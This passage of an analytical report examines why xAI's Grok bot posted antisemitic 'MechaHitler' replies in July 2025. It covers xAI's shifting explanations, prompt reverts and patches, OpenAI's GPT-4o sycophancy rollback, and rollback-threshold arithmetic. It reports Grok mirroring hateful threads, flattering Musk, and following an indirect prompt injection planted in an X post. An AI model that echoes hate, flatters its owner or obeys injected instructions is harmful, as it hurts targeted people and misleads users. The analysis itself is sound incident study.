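FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* supports part of this account. A source confirmed that GSA staff had met xAI representatives on 4 June, and an xAI service agreement on the website of Carahsoft, a government software reseller, contained the words "GSA Approved 6.26.25". By mid-August, Carahsoft had removed xAI's federal offering from its website, and the GSA had left Grok out of its new AI platform for federal staff.

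These details suggest that an arrangement was well advanced before July and had stalled by August, but they don't establish why it stalled. Musk had also fallen out with President Trump that summer, which alone could have slowed a government deal. The GSA said that the absence of a model was not "exclusion or a final determination". Its chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, told FedScoop that the agency would evaluate Grok 3 and Grok 4 together and take the results to a safety board.

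Several Democratic members of Congress criticised the government for working with xAI. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the Defense Department about its contract with the company, and *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags* (2025), an article her office posted on 10 September, summarises the letter. Warren cited the "offensive and antisemitic posts" as a main reason for concern, along with reports that the Trump administration had added xAI to the programme late. She asked for the full scope of xAI's work, how its contract differed from those of the other AI companies, and who would be accountable if Grok failed.

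The GSA arrangement was held up only briefly, whatever the cause. On 25 September, 79 days after the replies, GSA (2025) announced an agreement that gave each federal agency access to Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast for $0.42. It runs for 18 months, until March 2027, the longest term GSA had agreed with any AI company under the programme. FedScoop noted that the deal came only weeks after reports that an earlier one had collapsed. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would bring Grok into its internal networks, including classified ones.

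## What caused the July replies

xAI and Musk gave four explanations for the July replies in five days. On the evening of 8 July, the company's first announcement mentioned that users' feedback helped it "update the model where training could be improved", according to thezvi, in *No, Grok, No*, a long blog post of 9 July. Musk wrote that day that the bot had been too compliant with users. On 12 July the company blamed old instructions that a software update had brought back. Musk wrote on the same day that hours of work on the system prompt had not solved the problem, which put the blame on the foundation model, meaning the model as it comes out of its main training.

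Critics also suggested two other causes, the "politically incorrect" line that xAI had published on the Sunday and Musk's wish to give Grok his own politics. Several of these explanations can be true at once, because an instruction can make a model more compliant and training determines how the model responds to instructions.

### xAI's explanation of 12 July

xAI wrote that the root cause was an update to "a code path upstream of the @grok bot", the software that assembles the text the model receives. It called this "independent of the underlying language model", so by its account nobody had retrained or replaced the model. The update appended a block of deprecated instructions to the bot's input. This made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones.

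The block contained eleven instructions. Some were housekeeping, such as not including links and not promising to take any action for a user. Others described a character. Grok was a "maximally based and truth seeking AI" ("based" is internet slang for holding an opinion without caring whom it offends), and it was "extremely skeptical" of mainstream authority. xAI then ran what it called "multiple ablations and experiments". An ablation removes one part of a system to see what changes. The company concluded that three instructions had done the damage:

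- Grok should "tell it like it is" and not fear to offend "people who are politically correct".
- It should work out a post's "tone, context and language" and match them in its answer.
- It should write "just like a human" and be "engaging", without repeating what the post already contained.

"Maximally based" is not among the three, although The Blaze listed it with the commands that may have led to the offensive replies. xAI didn't publish its test results, so it is unclear whether the phrase had no effect or only a smaller one than the others. There is a stronger reason to rule out the "extremely skeptical" line. The Verge's *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* quotes it from the version that xAI published in May, so Grok was already using that line before July.

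xAI's statement is a little careless about the wording of the instructions, and anyone who wanted to repeat the tests would need the exact text. The first line xAI blames appears as "You tell like it is" in the full list and "You tell it like it is" further down. xAI also puts "follow the tone and context" in quotation marks, though none of the eleven instructions has that wording.

### From an extremist thread to an extremist reply

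The exchange under Andrew Torba's post shows how the three lines could work together. A user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with "this problem". The model received the question and the thread, followed by the old instructions.

The line about tone was probably meant to make Grok joke in joking threads and be serious in serious ones. But it has no exception for hateful threads, where Grok would have to express contempt to "reflect" the tone, and a polite correction would not follow the instruction.

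The instruction to reply "just like a human" and keep it "engaging" discourages refusal, since people taking part in such a thread would name somebody. The same line forbids repeating what the post already contains, so the model has to add something, and in a thread that already complains about Jews, the obvious addition is a worse complaint.

The line about telling it like it is removes the last reason for Grok to soften its answer and presents offending people as courageous.

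Grok's answer fits this reading. Maginative quotes it as adding that Hitler would "spot the pattern and handle it decisively every damn time". Grok was using the catchphrases of the far-right users it was talking to, in reply to a question that assumed their worldview.

xAI described the effects in similar terms. The lines steered Grok "to ignore its core values in certain circumstances" for the sake of engagement, as Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, reports. They also reinforced any leanings that users had already brought out in the thread, including hate speech.

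A bad reply could then make the next one worse, because Grok's own posts become part of the thread it reads. Thezvi explains that a model that has begun to write in a certain way predicts what that kind of writer would write next. CBS News reported behaviour that looks like this. Grok admitted several times that it had wrongly identified "Cindy Steinberg", then went back to making antisemitic comments about her, sometimes in the same conversation.

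### Facts that the old instructions don't explain

If xAI is right, only the public bot should have misbehaved, and that seems to be what happened. On 9 July thezvi wrote that by all reports the private Grok had behaved normally while the public one had not. These reports are limited evidence, because people share private chats less often and had less reason to provoke Grok where nobody was watching. Still, if the app was running the same model, they count against a fault in the model alone. They can't show whether the old instructions or Sunday's edit was the cause, because both affected only the bot.

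The timing is a bigger difficulty. *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* reports that the replies about "Jewish executives" in Hollywood came before xAI published the Sunday edit, which puts them at least a day before Monday night's code update. In the conversation, which Thezvi reproduces, a user asked Grok to explain a vague remark that watching films becomes almost impossible "once you know". Grok brought up "anti-white stereotypes" and "forced diversity". Another user asked whether a particular group was responsible, and Grok named Jewish executives. The users' questions led Grok to that answer, but neither user had mentioned Jews. xAI's statement covers 7 and 8 July and doesn't address this exchange, so something else must have contributed to it.

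The unprompted Nazi references that Engadget noted, and Grok's first remark about the Steinberg surname, are also awkward for an explanation based on copying the thread. There are at least three ways to reconcile these cases with xAI's account:

- One of the other old instructions told Grok that it "must mention" any news, backstory or world event related to a post. That could make it volunteer things, though xAI did not blame this line.
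- Users told Grok that it seemed to be drawing on far-right troll accounts, according to CBS News. Extremist text can reach the model through its searches even if the thread is clean.
- A message to Grok can contain invisible instructions, as thezvi points out, so a screenshot may not show everything the model received.

The word "deprecated" normally means that something was once in use. If the same instructions had run on the bot earlier, Grok presumably didn't call itself MechaHitler then, because people would have noticed. Something else must then have been different in July, such as the model or the rest of the prompt. xAI gave no dates for the earlier use and published no prompts before May, so nobody outside the company can check this.

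### The "politically incorrect" line

On 8 July the obvious suspect was the newly published line that allowed Grok to make "politically incorrect" claims.

If this line was enough to cause the Nazi replies, they should have started when the edit went live, about 31 hours before the code update, assuming the edit took effect when xAI published it. The replies reporters documented from those hours are partisan, and some are offensive, but the praise of Hitler comes from the Tuesday. The New York Times's tests of the July prompt through the API likewise found a shift in Grok's political answers.

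Thezvi thought the line was far too mild to have caused the replies. "I don't believe that this change alone could cause what happened," he wrote, and he was confident that adding it to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would have done nothing similar. He was relying on experience with those systems, not a test on Grok, but he was right that the published text left something out. Three days after he wrote this, xAI disclosed the old instructions.

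xAI evidently didn't consider the line dangerous either. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* quotes revised instructions that still permit politically incorrect claims but now require Grok to support them with "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims".

A different part of the Sunday edit may have mattered more. Thezvi quotes Wyatt Walls, who noticed that xAI had made "a much larger change" two days earlier and had removed lines about being cautious with X posts and search results. In the May version of the prompt, xAI had told Grok that the results it received "are NOT your beliefs". If that warning was among the deleted lines, Grok lost it less than two days before the code update added an instruction to copy the tone of a thread. It may have taken both changes to cause the replies.

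### A model that was too compliant

Musk's remark of 9 July fits many of the replies. Judging by thezvi's discussion of the exchange, the name "MechaHitler" came up when a user offered Grok a choice between it and "Gigajew". Anna Salamon, whom he quotes, thought it unfair to say that Grok was "proclaiming itself" MechaHitler. Thezvi thought the description was only a bit of a stretch, since he didn't think other chatbots would have fallen for the trick.

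There is large-scale evidence that Grok gives in to this kind of pressure. For *@GrokSet* (2026), Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues collected 182,707 public conversations with the bot from March to early October 2025, containing about 1.1 million posts. A program that detects abusive language flagged 366 of Grok's replies, or 0.09%. Three people read all 366 and found that Grok had rarely been abusive without prompting. In most cases, either a user had told Grok to play a character (persona adoption) or a user had sworn and Grok swore back (tone mirroring).

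In one example of mirroring, a user asked Grok why a dead animal's feet moved in boiling water, then cursed at it with a slur. Grok explained the science correctly in equally foul language, copying the user's manner but none of the user's opinions. On 8 July it adopted users' opinions as well, so ordinary compliance doesn't seem to be enough to explain those replies.

The 0.09% can't serve as an estimate for that day. The program found no threats or "identity attacks", even though the period includes the Hitler replies and the rape fantasies about a Minnesota lawyer. Either those posts are missing from the data or the program failed to recognise them. Migliarini and colleagues, who had halved their sampling rate in July, warn that X may have deleted the worst posts before they could collect them, and they call their figure a lower bound.

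The dataset doesn't show whether Grok needs an instruction to mirror users, either. In one example, from 17 March, Grok opened a factual answer by insulting the user. The model could do this without an instruction, but the old instructions might already have been in use in March, in which case the reply would be an early effect of them.

Musk's explanation, that the model was too compliant, doesn't account for the sudden change in July, since users should then have been able to get similar replies in June. The instruction to mirror the thread, which xAI blamed, would explain the change because it would have made an already compliant model more compliant.

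### Training

A model can write in the style of a neo-Nazi forum only if it learned that style in training. Most large models do learn it, because developers train them on huge amounts of text from the internet. Training on such text therefore doesn't fully explain why Grok used the style so readily.

On 9 July thezvi thought fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) was the most likely explanation, for lack of other ideas. Musk's request in June for "divisive facts" to train on made this plausible. Thezvi also raised the possibility of emergent misalignment, an effect found in experiments where a model trained to give harmful answers in one narrow area, such as writing insecure code, may start giving malicious answers in other areas. Training a model towards one set of political views could conceivably have a similar effect.

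There is no direct evidence that this happened to Grok. A retrained model should have caused problems in the app too, unless the app was running a different version or its own prompt prevented them. Grok also kept giving answers that nobody training a far-right model would want. It blamed cuts by Trump and Musk for flood deaths, and CBS News quotes a post that called Hitler's actions "genocidal horrors".

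That inconsistency fits better with a prompt that conflicted with the model's training. A poster called roon, quoted by thezvi, argued that a prompt can push a model to the right but makes it a "clownish insecure bundle of internal contradictions". He thought that changing its outlook properly would take thousands of good training examples.

Musk's remark about the foundation model supports part of this. If hours of rewriting the prompt didn't give him the Grok he wanted, the prompt wasn't the only thing shaping its answers. However, he was describing how hard it is to find a good prompt, not what went wrong on 8 July, so both he and xAI could be right.

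### Deliberate steering

The Decoder called xAI's apology "a flimsy excuse" and traced the whole affair to Musk's efforts to build his political stance into the model. There is plenty of evidence of such efforts. Musk publicly complained about particular answers, xAI changed the prompt soon afterwards, and the company continued to permit politically incorrect claims after the scandal.

It is much less likely that anyone at xAI wanted Grok to praise Hitler. The posts appeared the day before Grok 4 launched, and xAI deleted them and switched off the bot's text replies. Thezvi, a critic of xAI, thought it clear that everyone involved would rather Grok hadn't answered this way.

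Steering can still be part of the cause if it had unintended effects. Goedecke discusses a strange reply from the same period, in which a user asked Grok about Musk and it answered in the first person, as if it were Musk. He guessed that xAI had told Grok to respond to issues as Musk would, to move it away from the usual friendly, left-leaning chatbot. If he is right, an instruction meant to change Grok's opinions may well have also led it to use "I" when asked about Musk.

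xAI's account is therefore compatible with deliberate steering. The old instructions may have set off the replies on 8 July, and Musk's aims may explain why the company wrote such instructions.

### Experiments on Grok's prompts

The direct way to test a suspected line in the prompt is to run the same model on the same posts with and without that line. xAI says it did this with the old instructions. It hasn't said how many threads it used, how it scored the replies or how often each version went wrong, so others can't assess its result.

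In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues ran such a test on a different Grok feature, X's "Explain this post" button, which has Grok write three short pieces of context. One of the four guidelines in the button's published prompt is to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". The researchers ran 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts through Grok 4.1 Fast five times each with the full prompt, and had another AI model classify the resulting 1,170 statements.

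They measured how much more often Grok backed up a pro-life post than a pro-choice one:

$$\beta_{\text{sup}} = P(\text{pro-life claim} \mid \text{pro-life post}) - P(\text{pro-choice claim} \mid \text{pro-choice post})$$

An even-handed system would score zero. Grok scored 0.24, with a 95% credible interval of 0.09 to 0.38, meaning it supported pro-life posts about 24 percentage points more often. Tsirtsis and colleagues repeated the experiment four times, leaving out one guideline each time. Including the "based insights" line raised the score by 0.20 (0.11 to 0.28). Without that line, they found no statistically significant bias.

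The experiment shows that one vague line can tilt Grok's answers. The line doesn't mention abortion, so the direction of the tilt came from the model, presumably because of what terms like "based" and "mainstream narratives" tend to appear alongside in its training text. The experiment isn't direct evidence about July, because the product, the model and the subject were all different, and "based insights" wasn't one of the lines xAI blamed.

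In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) asked whether an outsider could detect a change to a prompt without seeing the prompt. They ran Grok 4 with its published prompt and with a version they had rewritten to favour a conservative Christian worldview. They converted the answers to general questions into lists of numbers representing the answers' meaning, and tested whether the two sets differed by more than chance would explain. The method flagged all 37 comparisons in which the prompt had changed and none of the 13 in which it hadn't.

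Regular samples of this kind from the bot could have shown whether its behaviour shifted on the Friday, the Sunday or the Monday night, but not why. The method is also so sensitive that it can flag a change as trivial as a typing error in a prompt. Kröger and Barkett couldn't test the faulty May prompt because xAI never released it.

Even a careful ablation can mislead if it varies only one of two causes. The following figures, which are invented, show abusive replies per 1,000 hostile threads under four versions of the bot.

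| | Without the old instructions | With the old instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt before Sunday's edit | 1 | 4 |
| Prompt after Sunday's edit | 2 | 60 |

The number is 60 with both Sunday's edit and the old instructions in place. Removing only the old instructions lowers it to 2, and undoing only the edit lowers it to 4. Someone who ran just one of these tests would blame whichever part they had removed. Only a test of all four versions shows that the damage comes from the combination. xAI's statement doesn't mention whether its experiments varied anything other than the appended block.

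### The first fix and the wrong line

On the evening of 8 July, xAI deleted a line permitting "politically incorrect" claims from the published prompt. Four days later, it blamed the replies on a different, outdated instruction about offending people who are "politically correct". The two are easy to confuse, and The Decoder's article on the apology describes the outdated instruction in words that match the published line.

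If xAI's account is right, deleting a sentence from the prompt would not have changed the upstream software, and the model would have received the three blamed lines again with the next question. Whether the deletion would have helped depends on how the causes combined. With the invented figures above, undoing Sunday's edit removes most of the abuse, but it removes almost none if the old instructions could do the same harm on their own.

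Nobody could tell from the bot's behavior which was true, because it had already stopped answering in text. xAI may have removed the line only as a precaution while it kept investigating. But anyone following the public repository that evening could reasonably have concluded that deleting the suspicious line had solved the problem. xAI later described a different fix, in which it deleted the appended block, rewrote the surrounding code and ran the bot again on simulations of the threads that had triggered the replies.

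### Instructions and dispositions

"Independent of the underlying language model" is a fair description if it means that no change to the model set off the replies, but it is misleading if it suggests that the model played no part in them. The instruction to reflect the tone of a post is not itself hateful, and a model that reliably refuses to join in with abuse might follow it and produce nothing worse than slang.

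*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining (2026)* gives an idea of what a model may already contain. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait, in this case evil. The researchers artificially strengthened this activity while the model continued a neutral opening about a person who finds a flaw in a system. The model wrote about a man who longs to "wreak havoc on the entire world". Nothing in the request was malicious, so the malice came from a pattern the model already had. The experiment did not involve Grok, and strengthening a pattern from inside is a cruder method than writing a prompt, but the result helps show how an ordinary-looking line in a prompt could bring out something its author didn't put there.

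The prompt was only part of the cause. Deleting the three lines removed one trigger but did not change the model's tendencies, which other triggers could still activate. On 15 July, Willison (2025) quoted xAI's description of a new fault, this time in Grok 4. The model had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet, found the viral posts about "MechaHitler" and gave that as its name.

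## What reverting a prompt can and cannot undo

xAI responded to the surname fault with yet another change to a prompt, one of at least six between 8 and 15 July.

### Six edits in eight days

The edits affected two products, and in most of them xAI added new wording instead of restoring old wording.

| Date | Product | What xAI did | Kind of hotfix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 July | @grok bot | Deleted the line permitting "politically incorrect" claims | Revert of one line |
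| 11 July | @grok bot | Added instructions to distrust the media and think independently | Forward patch |
| By 13 July | Grok 4 | Added a line against taking opinions from Musk's public remarks | Forward patch |
| 15 July | Grok 4 | Required "independent analysis" | Forward patch |
| 15 July | Grok 4 | Told the model not to look itself up on the web or X | Forward patch |
| 15 July | @grok bot | Brought back an earlier prompt, including the "politically incorrect" permission | Revert |

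The table leaves out the removal of the appended block and the rewriting of the software because these changed the code, not the prompt files.

On 11 July xAI tried to change Grok's general attitude by telling it to act more independently and to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media", according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Grok was also told to trust its own "knowledge and values" and always assume bias, both in the media and on X, according to The Decoder's article on the apology. Shortly before the Hitler replies, xAI had removed lines about treating X posts with caution. The new warning about X restored some of that caution in different words and may have been a repair.

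The July edits also changed answers unrelated to antisemitism. With the prompt of 8 July, Grok answered that the number of genders was "potentially infinite". With the prompt of 11 July, it called that idea "subjective fluff" and claimed that scientifically there are two. heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* reports the same swing in Grok's political answers more generally, which moved clearly to the left with the first update after the Hitler replies and moved back days later. That first update was presumably the deletion of the "politically incorrect" line. If so, xAI's emergency removal of one sentence changed Grok's answers to ordinary political questions as a side effect.

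### The return of the "politically incorrect" line

xAI had removed the permission only briefly, as *Grok will no longer call itself Hitler* points out. Grok 4 seems never to have lost it. On 11 July The Decoder found a similar permission in Grok 4's prompt, although xAI had just taken it out of Grok 3's, and MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* found it there in mid-July next to the new line about independent analysis. Even the date of the return is a little uncertain, because by the time of the apology xAI's revised instructions already allowed politically incorrect claims if Grok had empirical evidence for them. That text may have belonged to a different product's prompt, or the permission may have come back in two steps.

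The line's return fits xAI's view that it was harmless. Through its experiments, xAI had traced the problem to three other instructions, and the line only ever covered claims that were "well substantiated". xAI had deleted it as a precaution and had no reason to leave it out permanently.

The line's return also shows that a revert provides very little assurance, because it doesn't commit the company to keeping the change. xAI restored the line a week after publicly removing it, and didn't need anyone's permission. If the line and the old instructions together caused the damage in July, xAI had restored one of the two causes, and safety depended on the other never getting back into the input. The line may well have been harmless by itself.

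If xAI restored the earlier wording on 15 July, that edit was itself a revert. The restored version was presumably the one from 6 July, which had been live during Grok's worst replies, and xAI was now running it with software it had rewritten only days before. The edit therefore didn't return Grok to a state known to have worked, although people tend to assume that earlier versions are safe.

### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

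xAI had nothing to revert when Grok 4 started checking Musk's opinions, because no line in the prompt told it to. For AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025), reporters asked "Should we colonize Mars?" The model began its research with Musk's latest posts on the subject and gave his opinion as its main answer. Jeremy Howard, an Australian entrepreneur and researcher, got similar behaviour when he asked for a one-word answer on Israel and Palestine.

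Grok considered Musk's views even when he hadn't stated any on the topic. Asked whom it supported for mayor of New York, Grok checked the polls and searched Musk's posts, where it found nothing about the election. It still wrote that Zohran Mamdani's plans, such as a higher minimum wage, "could conflict with Elon's vision". In AFP's tests, most questions didn't lead Grok to consult Musk's views. The Decoder gives a question about the best type of mango as an example of one that didn't.

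The prompt asked for sources from all sides of a dispute. Simon Willison, who reproduced Grok's searches for Musk's views, thought the model had probably inferred on its own that those views were relevant, from the facts that xAI had built it and Musk owned xAI. "Who do you support" led to a search for Musk, while "Who should one support" produced a longer answer with a table of arguments for and against. That fits Willison's explanation, since only the first question asks for the model's own opinion.

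Grok 4 had been public for less than two days when AFP published its tests, so there was no older Grok 4 to go back to. xAI could have moved everybody back to Grok 3, but that would have meant withdrawing its new flagship in launch week. It patched the prompt instead. By 13 July, xAI had instructed the model not to form preferences from its developers' public statements. On 15 July, it changed the prompt again to require "independent analysis" and rule out "any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". The second change suggests that the first hadn't worked well enough, though xAI didn't say so.

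In its patch for the surname problem, xAI told the model that, on questions about itself, "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted". Willison (2025) notes that xAI later added the words "even when asked" to the instruction, presumably because users could still get the model to search for information about itself by asking it to.

Forward patches tend to grow this way, as each addition closes a gap someone has found but can open another. A model that strictly follows the surname patch won't look up any news about Grok, so it can't properly answer a user who asks what happened on 8 July. The patch also includes an instruction to present "the identity you already know", meaning whatever the model learned in training. That instruction doesn't help if the problem comes from training.

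### What happened when reporters replayed the prompts

The best evidence of how far these edits moved Grok's politics is an analysis The New York Times published in September 2025. The reporters used the API to ask Grok 41 questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under its successive prompts, and collected thousands of answers. They used the same questions and the same API throughout, so a difference between two dates should mostly reflect the prompt.

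By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to more than half of the questions to the right, especially those about government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage FlowingData quotes from the article. Of the 41 questions, that means at least 21 moved right, roughly 14 moved left, and only a handful were unchanged. The Decoder's summary that Grok "still" leaned left on social topics understates the second finding, because the same series of edits that moved some answers right moved others left.

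Nobody at xAI is likely to have wanted that. An instruction such as "be politically incorrect" doesn't specify which way to lean on each subject, so the direction depends on the model, as it did in the abortion experiment by Tsirtsis and colleagues. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told the Times that Grok is "not that easy to control" and pointed out that it criticises Musk and his positions every day. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) quotes him.

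The reporters also tried a version for businesses, which they called "Unprompted Grok" because it runs without the editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT or Gemini, though "neutral" is relative here, since eWeek mentions studies in which most big chatbots leaned left. The Decoder concluded that the public Grok's slant was a deliberate editorial choice. That seems right for the economic questions, but less so for the answers that moved left.

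Judging by this comparison, most of the slant seems to come from the prompt, so removing the instructions should remove most of it.

The reporters could replay only the prompts that were available, which excluded the February line about Musk and Trump and the edit of 14 May. The instructions that xAI blamed for the Hitler replies weren't in the published history either, as Willison pointed out when the company's statement appeared. Replaying the 7 July prompt therefore tests Grok without those instructions.

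The API also leaves out the thread and the earlier analysis that the bot on X receives with each question. If xAI changed the model behind the API between May and the date of the tests, the old prompts were running on a model they had never been used with. The Times measured how the published wording affects answers on a survey, not what the bot would have posted under an angry thread on the same day.

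### The attraction of a quick edit

xAI had an obvious reason to keep going back to the prompt, since editing it could change Grok's answers overnight, faster than any retraining. When Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to "fix that by morning". The new answer was "low fertility rates", one of his own favourite causes, as WUSF (2025) recounts.

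Editing a system prompt requires no training run or new data, and a company that keeps its old versions can restore one within minutes if the new one turns out worse. If a company finds a fault in newly trained weights, it has to either accept the fault or give up everything else the training improved.

These are good reasons to use a hotfix in an emergency. If a bot is insulting people, a crude instruction that stops most of the insults in ten minutes is better than a careful fix that takes three weeks. In February and May 2025, someone had added a bad line to the prompt, and removing it was the obvious remedy. People dispute whether Grok's answers about Musk fully recovered after February, but in May Grok stopped posting paragraphs about South Africa under unrelated posts, such as pictures of dogs.

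Relying on a quick prompt edit becomes a problem when the company has no other remedy or can't identify which part of the system is at fault.

### A stopgap and a rollback at OpenAI

OpenAI dealt with a similar emergency in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, made it sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with users too readily. The updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI first edited the prompt and then replaced the model.

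The company gave the dates in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which it posted on 2 May:

- It started rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April.
- Staff watched the early usage for two days, and by Sunday they knew that something was wrong.
- Late on Sunday night, 27 April, they changed the system prompt to "mitigate much of the negative impact quickly".
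- On Monday 28 April they began a full rollback to the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

On 29 April, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the rollback of the GPT-4o update was complete for free users and still under way for paying ones. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reproduces his post, which matches OpenAI's timeline.

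OpenAI needed the second step because the flattery was in the weights. In one stage of training, the company has the model write sample answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes reward an answer for agreeing with them. This signal and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal, which had been keeping the flattery down.

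When GPT-4o became sycophantic, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt as a temporary workaround until the old model was back. The earlier prompt had told the model to "try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking", while the new one asked it to avoid "sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had now found an antidote. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, initially blamed the "vibe" line. He later added a correction. OpenAI had confirmed that the line wasn't the cause, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer than the fault had existed.

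OpenAI's "vibe" line closely resembles the instruction that xAI blamed in July, which told Grok to reflect the tone of a post. OpenAI concluded that its own line was not the cause. Both companies may be right, since their models and settings differed. But OpenAI's case shows that an instruction can look like an obvious cause without being one, and that this can mislead people inside the company as easily as people outside.

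OpenAI took these steps in a sensible order. The prompt edit reduced the harm during the day or more that the company needed to restore a model it knew, and the patch became unnecessary once that model was back. OpenAI took 24 hours over the rollback "to manage stability and avoid introducing new issues". At the time, 500 million people a week used ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

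xAI's remark about Grok 4, that a fix to the model was on its way, promised a second step of the same kind. The company gave no date for it.

### What stays behind after an edit

Editing a prompt doesn't change the model's tendencies. Willison's *14 posts tagged “grok”* quotes Ian Bicking, who thought it credulous to blame a prompt at all for the July replies, because "other models can't be pushed into racism" by a small change of wording. His claim was too strong, since nobody had run the same instructions on the other models and threads, but he was right that the model mattered as well as the prompt.

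Reverting a prompt also doesn't remove the material that Grok retrieves, which can contain instructions of its own. Shortly after Grok 3 came out, Fabian Stelzer, a user on X, tested how far a stranger's post could steer it. He wrote a post containing a nonsense word, "FriedGangliaPartyTrap", and a request in ornamental letters that Grok play along and write a haiku. Afterwards, anyone who used the word in a question to Grok got a haiku about an AI product, because Grok had searched X, found the post and followed its instructions. Engineers call this indirect prompt injection.

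Grok's own replies become part of this material, as they did in the surname fault, because X can delete the posts but not the screenshots, jokes and news reports about them. Deleting a post also doesn't help the woman whom Grok wrongly identified as the author of a hateful post if people have already shared the picture.

Finally, a forward patch is a new risk until someone tests it, and xAI made four between 11 and 15 July, which left very little time for testing.

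### Praise for Musk in November 2025

Four months after xAI told Grok 4 to ignore what Musk believed, Grok began to praise him extravagantly. It called him the "undisputed pinnacle of holistic fitness" and wrote that he was fitter than LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein. xAI appeared to be deleting these posts as they attracted attention, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*. In another post that later disappeared, Grok wrote that it would rather vaporise Slovakia than lose Musk's brain.

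Musk wrote that people had manipulated Grok "by adversarial prompting into saying absurdly positive things about me". Some people certainly tried to do this once the joke had spread. But The Daily Beast reported that many of the questions were open-ended, and Grok seemed to produce the praise without being led to it. Musk's explanation in July, that Grok had been too compliant with users, also failed to account for answers that users had not tried to elicit.

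xAI again answered with a forward patch. It changed the prompt on GitHub to limit the bot's use of older posts by Musk and xAI as sources, according to Particle.news' *Grok's Founder‑Flattering Answers Lead to Deletions and System‑Prompt Change*. This is a news aggregator's summary, so the details deserve some caution. Within hours of the deletions, the bot was giving different answers and referring to its earlier mistake.

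The episode was a fair test of the July patches, and they did poorly. xAI had written them for questions on which Grok might borrow Musk's opinion. They didn't cover how Grok should rate Musk himself, and a similar bias appeared there. xAI had also released a new model, Grok 4.1, around the time of the replies. The company didn't publish enough to show whether the flattery came from the new weights, in which case the patch treated a symptom, or from old posts that Grok was finding on X, in which case it addressed the cause. Either way, months after promising to fix the underlying model, xAI was still using the prompt to limit how much Musk's posts influenced Grok.

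### Exposure time

Suppose that a bot posts 1,000 replies an hour and that a faulty change makes 2% of them abusive. All the figures in this example are invented. The number of bad replies is

$$B = r \times p \times T$$

where *r* is the number of replies per hour, *p* is the share that are bad and *T* is the exposure time in hours. Over 16 hours, which is xAI's figure for July, this gives 1,000 × 0.02 × 16 = 320 bad replies. Over one hour it gives 20.

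The exposure time has three parts:

$$T = T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{edit}}$$

If the edit takes five minutes and Grok posts 20 bad replies an hour, fewer than two of the 320 appear during the edit. A tool that halved the editing time would prevent less than one bad reply, whereas noticing the fault an hour earlier would prevent 20.

xAI's timeline for July, which runs from about 11 p.m. to 3:13 p.m. Pacific, allows a rough split. If staff noticed the replies at 8 a.m., detection took nine hours, and investigating and deciding took a little over seven. At the rate in the example, that makes 180 bad replies before anybody at xAI knew and about 144 afterwards. If they noticed just before noon, the figures are 260 and 64. The time it took to carry out the decision hardly matters in either case.

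OpenAI's timeline was similar. About two days passed between the end of the rollout and the prompt edit on Sunday night, and OpenAI spent nearly all of that time monitoring the situation and deciding what to do.

Some remedies are quicker to choose because they require less knowledge of the fault. Switching a bot off, as xAI did in July, requires no diagnosis. A revert requires only a record of what changed and when, but the record must cover the code as well as the prompt. To write a useful forward patch, somebody first has to find the cause. xAI probably hadn't found it by the evening of 8 July, when it deleted a prompt line that it later ruled out as the cause.

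A rollback threshold would have shortened the first two parts. Suppose a filter checks every reply and normally flags about one an hour, mostly by mistake. The company decides in advance to withdraw any change if the filter flags more than five replies in an hour. The filter catches half of the 20 abusive replies produced each hour, so the fault adds ten flags an hour. If flags arrive independently, the total has a 96% chance of exceeding five in the first hour. The company would then withdraw the change after about 20 bad replies instead of 320. With no fault, the same rule would give a false alarm about once in ten weeks, which seems tolerable.

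The calculation depends heavily on the filter. If it detects only one abusive reply in twenty, the flags rise from one an hour to two, and crossing the threshold would take about two and a half days on average. This is a realistic worry, since the program Migliarini and colleagues used may have failed to detect the Hitler replies.

The abuse in July was also probably less steady than in the example, because the far-right users who drew out the worst replies seem to have arrived later in the day. A check of only the first hour, which began at 2 a.m. in New York, might have found nothing wrong. The threshold would have had to apply to every hour of the day, including those when the engineers who made the change were asleep.

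## Review and testing of system prompt changes

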